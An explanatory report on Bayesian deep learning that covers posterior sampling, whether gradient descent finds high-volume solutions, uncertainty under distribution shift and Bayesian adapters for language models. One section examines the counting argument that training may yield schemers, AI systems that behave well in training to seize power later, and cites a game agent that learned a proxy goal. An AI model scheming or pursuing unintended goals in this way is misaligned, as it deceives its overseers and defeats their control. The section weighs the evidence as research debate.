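Faster samplers have made it possible to repeat the comparison with networks much larger than ResNet-20. Sommer and Rügamer, who advocate sampling, compiled these results on images in their 2026 position paper:

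| Network | Data | Alternative | Log-likelihood, alternative | Log-likelihood, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11 million weights | CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million weights | Imagenette | Deep ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million weights | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic weight averaging | −0.56 | −0.31 |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them through attention. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct labels rose from 0.74 to 0.77 for ResNet-18 and from 0.37 to 0.46 for the transformer. Accuracy changed less, rising from 90% to 91% for ResNet-18 and staying at 77% for the transformer.

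The first two comparisons use pSMILE, which Sommer helped develop. Sommer and Rügamer add that sampling also beat variational inference and the Laplace approximation in the ResNet-18 study. The third comparison, from a 2025 study by Paulin and colleagues, uses a weaker baseline, stochastic weight averaging, which combines the weights from one training run into a single network. It therefore shows whether averaging over many networks beats using one, but provides little evidence on whether sampling beats an ensemble.

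None of these samplers uses an acceptance test, and nobody has an exact posterior for networks of this size. The results are good evidence that averaging over approximate samples gives better probabilities than the alternatives in the table, but weaker evidence about the exact posterior. If the chains stay near their trained starting points, the improvement could come as much from the quality of those points as from Bayes' rule.

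### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The missing experiment is an accurate sample from the posterior of a network trained with augmentation, using a likelihood that is a real probability distribution. One way to build the likelihood is to fix $K$ copies of each image in advance and average the network's probabilities over them, instead of its log-probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x_k, w)$$

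If a network that classifies photographs as "cat" or "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph and 0.5 on its mirror image, averaging the two predictions gives 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", which add up to 1. If the copies of each photograph stay fixed, the gradient contains no randomness, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can use it.

The experiment would compare posteriors at several temperatures with a single SGD network and a deep ensemble, all trained on the same copies and tuned on the same validation data. If T = 1 predicted best and beat the SGD network, miscounted data would explain the original effect on CIFAR-10. If a colder posterior still predicted best, and separate chains agreed in their predictions, the approximation would be an unlikely cause. Repeating the runs with different priors, and on images that many people had labelled independently, could then distinguish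 a bad prior from a wrong assumption about label noise.

The obstacle is computation. Even on the 512 chips that Izmailov and colleagues used, a chain of 290 samples with ten copies of each image would take about four months at each temperature. A more realistic plan would use a faster sampler, after checking that it reproduces the HMC predictions on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues released those predictions for this kind of comparison.

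## Whether gradient descent finds what random sampling would find

On CIFAR-10, individual Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples predicted worse than a network trained with SGD, which suggests that training does not simply draw from the posterior. However, those samples came from a posterior that allows some error on the training labels, whereas the volume hypothesis concerns networks that fit every label. Several groups have compared SGD with random sampling among such networks, and their results conflict.

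### Where a million training runs end

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits the training data $D$. One is the chance that SGD, started from random weights, ends at $f$. The other is the posterior probability, which is the chance of getting $f$ by drawing random weights and keeping only draws that fit every label:

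$$P_B(f \mid D) = \frac{P(f)}{P(U)}$$

As in the PAC-Bayes bound, $P(U)$ is the probability that random weights fit all the training labels. It is the same for every function, so functions that fit the labels differ in posterior probability only because they differ in $P(f)$, their probability under random weights.

Nobody can compare functions on every possible image, so Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a small test set. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. With 100 test images and two labels, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They trained the network a million times from different random starts (at least 10,000 times in other settings), stopped each run as soon as it made no training errors, and counted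 how often each function appeared. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide version of the network.

The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. This agreement is notable because the estimated posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a recurrent network on film reviews, and four variants of SGD.

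They explain the agreement between trained networks and posterior samples by the size of the differences in volume. If one solution fills $10^{50}$ times as much of weight space as another, more random starts will probably lead to it, even if the optimiser has biases of its own. If so, the agreement should weaken when the differences are smaller, and it did when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The trained networks then had a test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior samples, and about three quarters of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared among those samples.

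Test error also depended on the optimiser's settings. With Adam, it rose from 1.13% to 2.67% on MNIST as the batch size went from 32 to 512. Mingard and colleagues call this a second-order effect because it concerns how well a network generalises rather than why it generalises at all. Someone who wants the best network may care more about how well it generalises.

### How much the agreement shows

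The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so the posterior in these experiments only approximates that of the trained networks. The tasks all had two classes. Mingard and colleagues could not use more than 100 test images, because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of runs needed.

The two methods also agree more easily on small test sets. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent. Suppose a network gets two hard images wrong with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and all the others right. The four possible functions then have probabilities of 0.63, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03. Agreement on hundreds of functions may therefore mean only that both methods tend to get the same few images wrong. Small differences also grow with the test set, so if the two methods' probabilities for a function differ by the same factor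 of 2 for every 100 images, they differ by a factor of about $10^{30}$ on 10,000 images.

These results support the claim that SGD and the posterior favour similar functions on easy tasks with plenty of data, but they are weak evidence that SGD samples the posterior of a real network.

### Guessing weights until they fit

Guess & Check, the method of Chiang and colleagues, draws the weights of the actual network, so it needs no infinite-width approximation. They reported that its solutions predicted about as well as SGD's, but Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed this to poor starting weights for SGD, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is near zero and the gradients almost vanish once the network labels every training image correctly. Training then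 stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the training images.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images. With the original starting weights, SGD's average test accuracy was 83.6% and Guess & Check's was 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, which scales each layer's random weights according to the layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess & Check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these networks by a positive number does not change which class scores highest.

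Further training with SGD improved nearly all the networks that Guess & Check had found, even though they already fitted every training label. Good solutions therefore existed but occupied a small share of the volume, the opposite of what the volume hypothesis predicts.

Widening the networks improved SGD but left Guess & Check roughly unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the improvement to SGD. Deeper networks did worse under Guess & Check and either worse or no better under SGD, and they attribute this effect of depth to the architecture. These findings cover only two-class tasks with at most 32 training images, because guessing soon becomes impractical as images are added, and a random labelling of 32 images is right only about once in 4 billion tries.

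### Measuring volume without lucky guesses

The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, can estimate volumes that random guessing would never find. Pakman and colleagues used it on networks whose weights are all either −1 or +1, so that volume is simply a count of weight settings. Let $g(A, Q)$ be the number of settings that get $A$ training examples and $Q$ test examples right. The algorithm takes a random walk through the settings and learns $g$ as it goes:

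1. Start with $g = 1$ for every pair $(A, Q)$ and an update factor $F = e \approx 2.718$.
2. Propose flipping a few weights, which would take the network from $(A, Q)$ to $(A', Q')$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the network's current pair by $F$, and add one to that pair's count of visits.
5. When every pair has had at least about 80% of the average number of visits, reset the counts and replace $F$ with its square root. Stop when $\ln F$ falls to $2^{-17}$.

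Suppose a million settings have one pair of accuracies and only 1,000 have another. With the correct $g$, the walk always accepts a move from the common pair to the rare one but accepts the reverse move only once in a thousand tries, so it spends equal time at both. If the estimate of $g$ for a pair is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and step 4 raises the estimate. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

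### Larger training sets and conflicting results

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this algorithm to networks with continuous weights. They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as the energy, then moved all the weights at once using molecular dynamics, which simulates physical motion. They defined entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance. Earlier, in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) found that the largest-volume solutions to a small two-spiral classification problem had very high test accuracy.

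Yang and colleagues conclude that, among solutions with the same training loss, those that perform well on test data fill more of weight space than those that perform badly. They tested this on house prices, handwritten digits, small photographs and polymer properties. At each level of training loss, they compared the test performance that filled the most volume with the average of 40 to 200 SGD runs. The largest-volume solutions were usually better, although on the polymers they were only slightly better or comparable.

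Most of these networks were unusually small. The one for digits had 362 weights and was trained on 250 images. On a spiral regression problem, random sampling's advantage over Adam shrank as the layers widened from 30 to 1,000 units, where it disappeared. Peleg and Hein also found that gradient training improved relative to random sampling as networks became wider.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports a difference between sampled and trained networks that test accuracy alone would miss. Networks sampled from the high-entropy region and networks trained with AdamW both learned modular arithmetic and then memorised new, noisy examples. The sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. If training drew from the same distribution as the sampler, the two groups should have behaved alike.

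Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement between Peleg and Hein and Yang and colleagues. They tested three small convolutional networks on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The base and deeper networks had about 76,000 weights and the wider one about 152,000. Each cell gives the test accuracy in per cent for random sampling, full-batch gradient descent and SGD, in that order:

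| Data set and training examples | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
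| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

The figure for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training label. Nearly all random draws would have a test accuracy close to this figure, because the number of such settings falls steeply above and below it, and more steeply with more data.

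Averaged over the six combinations of network and data set, SGD led random sampling by 23 points with 30 examples, 10 with 300 and 8.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Mingard and colleagues' results fit this conclusion, since their correlation tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

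The trend is less clear in the individual results than in the averages. Between 300 and 600 examples, SGD's lead shrank in three of the six combinations and grew slightly in the other three. Accuracy gaps also tend to narrow as every method approaches 100%. On MNIST, random sampling with the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues found their advantage with only 40 training points on the two-spiral problem. Network width and task difficulty probably matter too.

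Full-batch gradient descent was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 cells, so the advantage of gradient training in these experiments does not seem to come from batch noise. However, both methods used the same step size, which may have suited one better than the other. Pakman and colleagues also caution that binary networks of this size differ from ordinary ones.

### The odds of drawing a language model

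Counting every solution is out of reach for a language model, but Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around a single trained network. Their figure for Pythia 31M, one in 10 to the power of 360 million, is the chance that random starting weights would land in a region around the trained weights where the predictions barely change. They define the region by a KL divergence from the trained network's predictions of less than 0.01 nats. To find its size, they pick random directions $u$, measure the distance $r(u)$ to the region's edge, and use

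$$\text{volume} = c_N \, \mathbb{E}_u\left[r(u)^N\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $c_N$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $N$ dimensions. The version for Pythia weights each point by the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights.

With 31 million weights, a direction in which the edge is 0.1% further away counts more than $10^{13{,}000}$ times as much. The average depends almost entirely on rare long directions, which a random sample usually misses, so the method tends to underestimate the volume. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling, but they say it's still unclear how close their estimates are. The Pythia figure amounts to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one. It may be this high partly because training moved some weights far outside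 their starting range, and partly because the method underestimates the volume.

The volume hypothesis concerns relative volumes, so the tiny probability is not evidence against it. Scherlis and Belrose compared the volumes of two copies of an image network with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by training it to do badly on a separate set of images while still fitting the training data. The poisoned copy ended with a smaller volume than the normal one. This supports a link between volume and good generalisation, but it doesn't show that SGD finds solutions in proportion to their volume.

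### The counting argument about scheming

A dispute in AI safety depends on the same question. The researcher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report about schemers, AI systems that would behave well in training to gain power later. He argues that many different goals could motivate a schemer, whereas a system that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. On this argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

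In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network learning to add four-digit numbers has $10^8$ possible input pairs, each with 19,999 possible answers. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions agree with all 992 training problems in their example, and almost all of them fail on new problems. If counting functions predicted the result of training, training should nearly always produce a network that fails, yet trained networks generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments are unsound in this area because such arguments assign equal probability to every possibility without justification. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

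The parallel refutes the inference from "most functions that fit are bad" to "training will find a bad one". But refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming, so it can't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. Belrose and Pope need their separate claims about what training favours to support that figure. They suggest, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. They treat these claims briefly and leave the details to a later essay.

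In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, critics including the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argue that one should count weight settings instead of functions. Simple functions have many more weight settings, so this count predicts that networks will generalise. The critics argue that it still favours unintended goals, because a network that settles on an arbitrary goal may need a shorter description than one with exactly the intended goal. Another commenter accepts that simple functions are favoured but doubts that this is still a counting argument, since the conclusion depends on the weighting. The same commenter cites a game-playing system that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always on the right. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training games was enough to correct the behaviour. Another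 reply grants that deception takes extra computation, which might count against it.

The newer experiments weaken both positions. Choosing uniformly among functions that fit the training data would give about 10% accuracy on new images in a ten-class task, but Pakman and colleagues' randomly drawn weight settings reached 75% on MNIST with 600 training examples. Counting weight settings therefore does not predict the failure to generalise in Belrose and Pope's parallel, so the parallel does not refute the corrected argument. However, gradient training did considerably better than random draws, especially with little data, so even an exact count of weight settings might not give the odds that training produces a schemer. Peleg and Hein found that SGD favours solutions whose class boundaries lie further from the data, but nobody has shown whether schemers would have that property.

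None of these experiments measured how much of the weight space schemers occupy. Each scored networks on test data from the same source as the training data, and a successful schemer would do well on such data. Under Mingard and colleagues' definition, a schemer and an honest network that gave the same test labels would count as the same function. The evidence therefore does not justify assigning a very high or very low probability to scheming.

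### Experiments that could decide it

A direct test would use training data that leave two behaviours open. For example, if every circle in the training images is red and every square is blue, a network could learn to classify by shape or by colour. $Q$ could then be the share of blue circles and red squares that the network classifies by shape. For a small enough network, the Wang–Landau algorithm would give the volume of weight space at each value of $Q$ among networks that fit the training data, and thousands of training runs would show how often SGD reached each value. If colour-based solutions filled ten times the volume of shape-based ones and SGD reached them about ten times as often, volume would predict which behaviour training produces when the data allow both. If the two ratios differed greatly, volume would be a poor predictor.

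Repeating this with continuous weights, wider layers and thousands of training examples would show whether SGD's remaining lead disappears or levels off. This would need a faster algorithm, because the calculations for 600 examples already took weeks. For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose suggest using the derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights to estimate the volume of starting points from which training reaches a given behaviour. That volume determines how often training produces the behaviour, so comparing it with the volume of the solution would test the hypothesis without a million training runs.

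## Whether the uncertainty estimates hold on new data and in language models

Most of the comparisons so far scored networks on test data from the same source as the training data. Uncertainty estimates matter most on other data, such as photographs from a different camera, patients of a different age, or questions that a language model can't answer. If the case for averaging is right, the model average should become less certain as inputs become less familiar. Ensembles handle such data better than single networks, but averages that approximate the posterior most accurately can do worse.

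### Calibration on corrupted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways at five strengths. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over these 80 corrupted test sets. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the sets exceeded.

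| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Mean-field inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

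Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption got stronger, and good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling can fail this way because it learns a single number from clean validation data. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier is 95% confident but only 80% accurate on clean photographs. A temperature of about 2.1 lowers its confidence to 80%. If blur then cuts the accuracy to 60% while the raw confidence stays at 95%, the rescaled confidence is still 80%.

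The ensembles held up best overall, and five networks gave most of the gain. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from having more weights. On MNIST, however, mean-field variational inference over the whole network was the most robust method, though Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. Even the best method could be badly overconfident. On bacterial DNA mixed with sequences from unfamiliar species, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

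### Weights that the training data never test

None of the methods in that benchmark computed an accurate posterior, so the results left open whether a better approximation would hold up better. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which approximates the posterior more closely, later proved to hold up worse, losing its lead over a single network on corrupted images. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why, and reports that the HMC average was 44% accurate on the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate, although it was more than five points better on clean images.

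Suppose one corner pixel is black, with intensity zero, in every training photograph. The weight that multiplies this pixel has no effect on the training predictions, so the likelihood is the same whatever its value. If the prior treats the weights as independent, this weight's posterior is the same as its prior. The MAP estimate sets the weight to zero, where the prior density is highest, but each draw from the posterior gives it a random value.

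For example, let a network's score for "cat" be

$$s = 2 - \max(0,\; x_1 + w x_2)$$

where $x_1$ measures some dog-like feature, $x_2$ is the corner pixel and $w$ has a standard Gaussian prior. The probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A clean photograph of a cat has $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, so every value of $w$ gives a probability of 0.88. Now suppose corruption raises $x_2$ to 10:

- The MAP estimate has $w = 0$ and still gives 0.88.
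- Half of the posterior draws have a negative $w$. The maximum is then zero, so these draws also give 0.88.
- The other half have a positive $w$, which lowers the score by $10w$. These draws give 0.17 on average.

The model average is therefore 0.52. One pixel seldom becomes that bright, but 100 pixels that were always black in training would have the same effect if each had an intensity of 1, because the sum of 100 independent standard Gaussian weights has a standard deviation of 10.

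The problem depends on the nonlinear maximum. In a model that is linear in its weights, positive and negative draws cancel out, so the mean prediction equals that of the MAP estimate. Gaussian process regression avoids the problem for the same reason.

Black pixels are a special case of a more general problem. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the training data, the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. If noise in new data makes the pixels unequal, that difference affects the predictions. Convolutional networks have no weight tied to a particular corner of the image, but the same argument applies to the small patches their filters cover.

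Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits in chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least made the posterior average much less accurate but hardly affected the MAP estimate. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the noise differed only in direction. Posterior averaging also did worse without artificial noise. When a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, it was almost 20 percentage points less accurate with posterior averaging than with the MAP estimate.

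The mechanism also explains why deep ensembles did well in the 2019 benchmark. Each member is close to a MAP estimate, so weight decay pushes its untested weights towards zero. MC dropout also starts from ordinary training. Without weight decay, SGD would leave the untested weights at their random starting values.

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is a better prior for the first layer:

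$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The prior variance is $\epsilon$ in any direction in which the inputs never vary. This prior made the posterior average competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, although the average still did worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped against noise but improved results little overall. The HMC runs used small networks and single chains of 100 samples, so they show the problem clearly but are weaker evidence of its size in large networks. The new prior's success suggests that the standard prior, rather than averaging itself, causes much of the problem.

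### Certainty where there are no data

A posterior can also be too certain about unfamiliar inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) describes a thought experiment with only two possible functions, which differ at every input. A few observations may be enough to identify the right one, and the epistemic uncertainty then disappears everywhere, including in regions the data never covered. In the earlier example, if the training data identified network A, the epistemic uncertainty would be zero even for a picture of a pizza.

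Whether uncertainty grows away from the data therefore depends on the prior over functions. Take a Gaussian process whose kernel falls with the distance $d$ between two inputs as $e^{-d^2/2}$. With one training example and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance of the function at a new input is

$$1 - \frac{e^{-d^2}}{1.1}$$

The variance is 0.09 at the training input, 0.67 at a distance of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. It detects unfamiliar inputs because the prior allows the function to take a wide range of values far from the data.

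Suppose the user knows that the function is periodic and chooses a periodic kernel. The variance is then 0.09 both at the training input and a hundred periods away. In a regression problem with periodic data, D'Angelo and Henning measured a test error of 0.014 with a periodic kernel and 0.029 with the distance-based one. The log marginal likelihood was also higher with the periodic kernel (−23.5 versus −27.6). This kernel predicted better but was useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so a user may have to choose between the two aims.

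The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network doesn't track distance either. On simple two-dimensional data, the resulting uncertainty did not follow the location of the training points, and HMC samples from finite networks showed the same pattern. Networks with cosine activations behaved much more like the distance-based kernel. These are small test problems, but they show that even an exact posterior over a standard architecture can fail to detect inputs unlike the training data, so a better approximation wouldn't necessarily help.

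### Recent benchmarks

The *probly* benchmark, published in November 2026, tested 23 methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It scored selective prediction by letting each method refuse the images it was least certain about and averaging its accuracy on the rest over all refusal rates. As in the HMC comparison, it scored the detection of unfamiliar images by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Unfamiliar images are "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" otherwise.

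| Method | CIFAR-10: selective | near | far | ImageNet: selective | near | far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
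| Deep ensemble | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

A credal wrapper turns an ensemble's predictions into a set of plausible probability distributions instead of averaging them. The credal wrapper and the plain ensemble both beat the single network in every column, but the three methods that approximate a weight posterior did not. Bayes by Backprop was worse than the single network at detection on both data sets. Temperature scaling, which involves no distribution over weights, beat both Bayes by Backprop and MC dropout in all four detection columns. The Laplace approximation had mixed results, but with one trained network it matched the ensemble on far images for ImageNet.

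Bayesian methods may do better when data are scarce, where averaging should in theory help most. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) used at most 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and found that Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. But Izmailov and colleagues found that posterior averages could be less accurate than the MAP estimate on very small training sets, perhaps because small samples leave more directions untested.

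Touré and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested a more realistic shift. They trained networks to predict deaths among adult intensive-care patients, then checked whether uncertainty, measured as disagreement between sampled networks, rose on records of newborns. The AUROC was 0.738 for a deep ensemble, 0.770 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.802 for their own method, which writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and puts independent Gaussians on their entries. A single network scored 0.500 because it has no other networks to disagree with, so that result doesn't test ordinary confidence scores. On adult patients, however, the ensemble had a much lower log loss than their method, 0.300 against 0.433.

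### Posteriors over a fine-tuned adapter

A large language model has billions of weights, and even a diagonal Gaussian would need an extra number for each. Researchers who want Bayesian language models therefore usually start with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune a model on a new task. LoRA freezes each pre-trained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, together called an adapter. For an input $h$, the layer computes

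$$z = W_0 h + BAh$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 256 times fewer. The Bayesian version averages predictions over the adapter alone:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W_0, A, B)\; p(A, B \mid D)\; dA\, dB$$

Placing the posterior over the adapter also makes statistical sense. Pre-training uses an enormous amount of text, but a fine-tuning set may have only a few thousand examples and leave the adapter's weights poorly determined.

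*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which leaves ordinary fine-tuning unchanged and adds the uncertainty afterwards:

1. Fine-tune the adapter as usual and treat the result as a MAP estimate.
2. Compute the Kronecker-factored curvature of the loss with respect to the adapter weights.
3. Use the resulting Gaussian, usually with the linearised network, to spread out the predictions.

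*BLoB* (2024), short for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning instead. It fits an independent Gaussian to each entry of $A$, as Bayes by Backprop does for a whole network, and keeps $B$ as ordinary weights. It makes the gradients less noisy with Flipout, which randomly flips the signs of the weight noise separately for each example in a batch.

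*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of Gaussian on $A$ but adds it to an already trained adapter.

Each entry in $A$ affects several weights at once through $B$, so independent entries still produce correlated changes to the full matrix, as in Farquhar's argument about products of weights. BLoB therefore captures some of the correlations that an ordinary mean-field fit lacks. Such posteriors capture uncertainty only in the few directions that the adapter can reach, and they treat the pre-trained weights as certain. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of these methods, nevertheless describes them as capturing uncertainty in the full weight space. If pre-training has left a false belief in $W_0$ and the fine-tuning data don't bear on it, the posterior cannot directly represent doubt about that belief.

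Results from 2026 show that the low-rank structure can save a lot of computation. Touré and Stephens trained a four-layer transformer from scratch to classify film reviews and used news articles as the unfamiliar text:

| Method | Accuracy on film reviews | Detection AUROC | Millions of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 82.5% | 0.657 | 49.6 |
| Bayes by Backprop, full matrices | 75.2% | 0.622 | 19.8 |
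| Low-rank matrices | 80.6% | 0.640 | 1.5 |

In a separate comparison, combining five low-rank networks raised the AUROC from 0.638 to 0.731 and cut the ECE from 0.166 to 0.054. The five together still had fewer parameters than one full Bayesian network. The networks were trained from scratch, so the result supports the low-rank form of the posterior but doesn't test adapters on a pre-trained model.

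A posterior over the adapter can also help a model retain what it has learned. Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on one book after another, using LoRA in its last attention layer. Ordinary training lowered the loss on each new book but raised it on earlier ones. When they used the Laplace posterior from each book as the prior for the next, the loss on the earlier books stayed low. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar had named this kind of sequential updating as a Bayesian advantage.

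### Unfamiliar text

The same group also tested detection on Llama 3, this time without LoRA. They fine-tuned the whole last attention layer on science textbooks, using ten parallel chains of SGHMC. The model then had to complete 100 scientific statements with the last word missing, first in English and then in Samoan. The AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separated the two languages:

| Model | Uncertainty used | AUROC | Loss on English statements |
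|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | Total | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| One network trained with SGD | Total | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten sampled networks | Total | 0.90 | 4.4 |
| Ten sampled networks | Epistemic part | 0.95 | 4.4 |

Sampling made the English predictions slightly worse, raising the loss from 4.20 to 4.4, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 1.5% to 1.2%. Sommer and Rügamer list the jump from 0.80 to 0.95 among their evidence that sampling works for large networks, but that jump combines two changes. Going from one network to ten raised the score from 0.80 to 0.90, and using only the epistemic part of the uncertainty raised it to 0.95. The results don't include an ensemble of ten networks trained with plain SGD, so we can't tell how much of the first gain came from posterior sampling rather than ensembling. Since a single chain had not helped, having several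 separately trained networks was probably important.

The task is also easy, because a simple language identifier could distinguish English from Samoan. Detecting an English question that the model will answer wrongly is much harder.

### False answers

Some methods for flagging a language model's false answers need only one set of weights. The one that takes the least compute uses the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its own answer. This probability can be misleadingly low because one meaning can have many wordings. If "Paris" and "It is Paris" each have a probability of 0.45, each looks doubtful, although the model answers Paris at least 90% of the time.

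Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing, using a second model that judges whether one sentence implies another. If ten answers to a question fall into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.90.

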